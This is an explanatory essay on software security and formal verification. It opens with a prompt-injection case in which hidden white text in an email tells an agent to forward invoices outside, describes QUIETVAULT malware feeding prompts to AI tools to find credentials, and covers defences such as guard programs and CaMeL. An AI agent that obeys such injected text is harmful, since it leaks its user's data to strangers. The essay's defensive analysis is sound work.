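In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Suppose an employee asks an agent that manages their email to summarise new messages and arrange meetings. A stranger sends an email with an instruction, perhaps in white text on a white background, to first forward the latest invoices to an outside address, and the agent may obey.

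The attack works because the language model inside the agent receives the employee's request and the stranger's email as a single sequence of text. SQL injection also mixes commands with data, but programmers can prevent it by keeping the two apart. A language model has no such separation. Developers can mark where the email starts and train the model to ignore instructions after that point, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

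Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose agent won't fall for such an attack. One obstacle is specifying which instructions the agent should follow. "Never follow instructions in an email" is too strict, because the employee may ask the agent to do what a colleague's email requests. "Follow only the instructions that the employee would want followed" is about right, but it isn't stated in the mathematical terms that a proof needs.

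The model itself is another obstacle. A proof about ordinary code uses its structure, such as the limit on a loop or the purpose of a variable. A language model consists of billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody understands them well enough to say why the model follows one instruction and not another. Testing every input is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10^5000 different emails that are 1,000 words or fragments long. Researchers have proved some things about smaller neural networks, typically that tiny changes to a particular picture don't change the network's answer, but this is very far from a proof about every email a stranger could write.

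Developers therefore rely on training and testing, which puts them back in a race with attackers. If a model resists 99% of injection attempts and each attempt has an independent chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 different versions has a 95% chance that at least one works.

Attackers have already turned AI tools against their owners. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a program that steals passwords and keys. It looked for AI tools on an infected computer and gave them prepared prompts to search for configuration files. The attacker had already broken in, but the incident shows that an attacker can use an agent's permissions. Many employers don't know which AI tools have such permissions. At the average company in Verizon's data, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers.

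### Limiting what an agent can do

A defender who can't prove that an agent will behave can still control what it is able to do. To send an email, for example, the agent must pass a request to a small ordinary program, called a guard, which checks the request against fixed rules and either carries it out or refuses. One rule might allow emails only to addresses the employee has approved.

The guard has a clear specification, so an engineer can prove that it enforces the rule for every request the agent could make. The proof doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, so it holds even if the stranger's email has taken complete control of the agent, just as the filter in Chlipala's example stopped a hijacked adding service from sending a zero.

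But the rule covers only where emails go. A misled agent can still give the employee a false summary, cancel a meeting or send an embarrassing reply to an approved address. Stricter rules prevent more of this but make the agent less useful. For example, an agent that can write only to known contacts can't answer new customers. If the guard asks the employee to confirm each exception, the attacker can try to make the request look routine, and a busy employee may approve it without reading it.

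CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, makes the rules more precise by tracking where information comes from. Suppose the employee asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in his last email. The work then goes as follows:

1. One model sees only the employee's request and turns it into a short program: find Bob's email, find the document it mentions, send that document to Bob.
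2. A second model reads the email and extracts the name of the document. It has no access to any tools.
3. An ordinary program carries out the steps and keeps a record of which values came from the email.
4. Before sending anything, it checks a rule, such as whether Bob is allowed to read this document.

A malicious email can make the second model pick the wrong document, but it can't add a step that sends invoices to a stranger. The rule in the last step limits the harm from a wrong choice. However, the agent fails at some tasks that an unprotected agent can do, especially when the steps depend on the contents of a message.

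### Code that will stay unproved

Most existing software could in principle have a specification, but it probably won't be proved to meet one for years. Much of the software in banks and governments is written in COBOL, a language from 1959. To prove something about COBOL code, someone first has to define mathematically what COBOL programs mean, and each vendor sold its own version of the language. A Strange Attractor cites a 1990s attempt that its creators said applied to only 40% of COBOL.

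AI could help define the other versions of COBOL or translate the programs into a newer language, as DARPA hopes to do with C. Proofs about machine code would not require defining COBOL, although they would need a model of the mainframe. In each case, someone still has to work out what the program is supposed to do, and the people who wrote it may have retired decades ago.

Concurrent code, in which several threads of a program run at once, is difficult for a different reason. Suppose one thread of a server checks that n is at most 16, but another thread changes n to 40 before the first copies the message into the buffer. The copy overflows even though the bounds check was correct. A prover must rule out such an overflow for every order in which the steps could happen. Two threads with 10 steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three in about 5.6 trillion.

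Provers can avoid listing all these orders by proving, for example, that only one thread at a time can change n. But they need such a rule for every piece of memory that threads share, and old programs often follow no clear rule. A Strange Attractor goes too far in saying that the frameworks for reasoning about concurrent systems are missing, because researchers at Yale verified CertiKOS, a small concurrent kernel, in 2016. But the version of seL4 for several processor cores still has no proof.

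Browsers and full operating systems are both concurrent and very large. The Chrome browser has about 50 million lines of code. If proof effort grows with the square of the size, as it seems to have done for seL4, verifying it without AI would take 500 million person-years. Nobody has a complete specification of a browser, partly because browsers have to display badly written web pages sensibly. For now, browser makers depend on patching. According to Galois, Mozilla used Mythos Preview and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined.

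Some devices won't get patches. Verizon reports that scans between June and October 2025 found 45,000 to 50,000 wireless modems whose maker no longer supported them and whose control page was open to the internet. Companies often installed such modems to connect sensors at remote sites, so replacing them is slow and expensive. Attackers use the modems to hide where their attacks come from.

### Why one verified library spread and another did not

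Verified software protects people only if they use it. Few people adopted miTLS, the verified library for protecting web traffic, while millions run code from HACL* every time they open Firefox.

miTLS and HACL* differ mainly in how much other people had to change to use them. Programmers would have to rewrite their applications to use miTLS. HACL* provides separate algorithms as C code, so Mozilla could replace one at a time in the library Firefox already used, without changing the rest of the browser. Even this took some work, because the generated code didn't match Mozilla's style and Mozilla's engineers had to be able to read and maintain it.

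Verification can also make software slower or faster. CompCert, the verified C compiler, can produce slower programs because it leaves out some optimisations that nobody has proved correct. But engineers at Amazon's cloud business found that verification gave them the confidence to try optimisations that would otherwise have seemed too risky.

Software companies have little commercial reason to delay a release until they have proved the product correct. If one company releases its product after a year and a rival spends another year on a proof, the first may have most of the customers by then. Buyers also can't easily tell which product has been proved correct, since both companies will advertise excellent security. If AI cuts that extra year to a few weeks, the delay will matter much less, but buyers will still need a trustworthy way to find out what the proof covers.

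### A small verified core

Engineers usually handle this unproved code by verifying a small core, such as seL4 on the HACMS helicopter, that keeps the rest in separate compartments.

Galois wants to start with the parts that enforce such boundaries: memory isolation, access control and cryptography. It describes proving a system correct as "the last patch you need". That may be nearly true for the proved part if the specification and assumptions are right, but whatever runs inside the compartments will still need patches.

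Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, responds to a well-known AI forecast in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He accepts that an attacker who alone has a superhuman bug-finder will find many flaws in the short term. But he expects defenders to win in the end if everyone has such tools, because developers can then find the bugs or prove the code correct before releasing it. He notes that engineers are also getting better at isolating programs and shrinking the code that everything else depends on.

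Buterin expects two kinds of flaws to remain. Some will arise because people's intentions are too complicated to state exactly. Others will be in less important software, where companies will prefer more features to fewer bugs. He thinks neither matters much for systems that people's lives depend on, because their owners have the resources to get the critical part right. This is a better argument than Galois's for leaving most software unproved, but it depends on defenders getting the tools in time and on the critical part being small and clearly specified.

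That part is often bigger than it looks. A Strange Attractor suggests verifying Firecracker, the 50,000-line program that keeps Amazon's cloud customers apart. According to the seL4 formula, this would take 500 person-years without AI, or five with a hundredfold speed-up. But Firecracker relies on KVM, a part of Linux with about 150,000 lines. Verifying KVM would take 4,500 person-years, or 45 with the same speed-up. KVM runs inside the Linux kernel, so a flaw elsewhere in the kernel could still break the isolation between customers. seL4 avoids this problem because it doesn't need Linux underneath it.

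Critics of the strategy object that an attacker will simply go for whatever the defender didn't harden. How serious this is depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a company has 20 compartments, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each one:

| What the attacker achieves | Without isolation | With perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into at least one compartment | 88% | 88% |
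| Reaches the customer database | 88% | 10% |
| Reaches the database when three other compartments may read it | 88% | 34% |

Without isolation, any break-in gives the attacker everything. Isolation probably won't prevent a break-in, but it makes the database much safer. The benefit shrinks when other programs have good reasons to use the data, as the last row shows. If the web shop has to read customer records, the core will also let an attacker who takes over the shop read them, so the attacker can get the contents of the database without controlling the whole machine.

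A more capable attacker weakens the strategy further. If AI raises the chance of breaking into each compartment from 10% to 50%, the attacker reaches the database in the last row 94% of the time. The core still works, but the programs allowed to read the data have become too easy to take over. To prevent this, the company has to let fewer programs read the database, limit how many records each can fetch, or verify those programs as well.

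Isolation helps most when the dangerous part of a system depends little on the parts outsiders can reach. For example, a small verified controller can run a water company's pumps and block unsafe pressures, whatever commands the office computers send. Galois reports that attackers used Claude and GPT models in 2026 to try to break into the water systems of Mexico's Monterrey area, which has more than five million people. A verified pressure limit would hold against any model, though attackers could still steal the company's customer records or shut down its billing.

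A company's core also can't protect it from other people's unprotected devices. Attackers can take over thousands of these devices and use them to flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Verizon found that the largest such attack in its latest data carried about three times as much traffic per second as the largest a year earlier. These attacks can work even if the website's own software has no flaws, and the website's owner can't patch the attacking devices.
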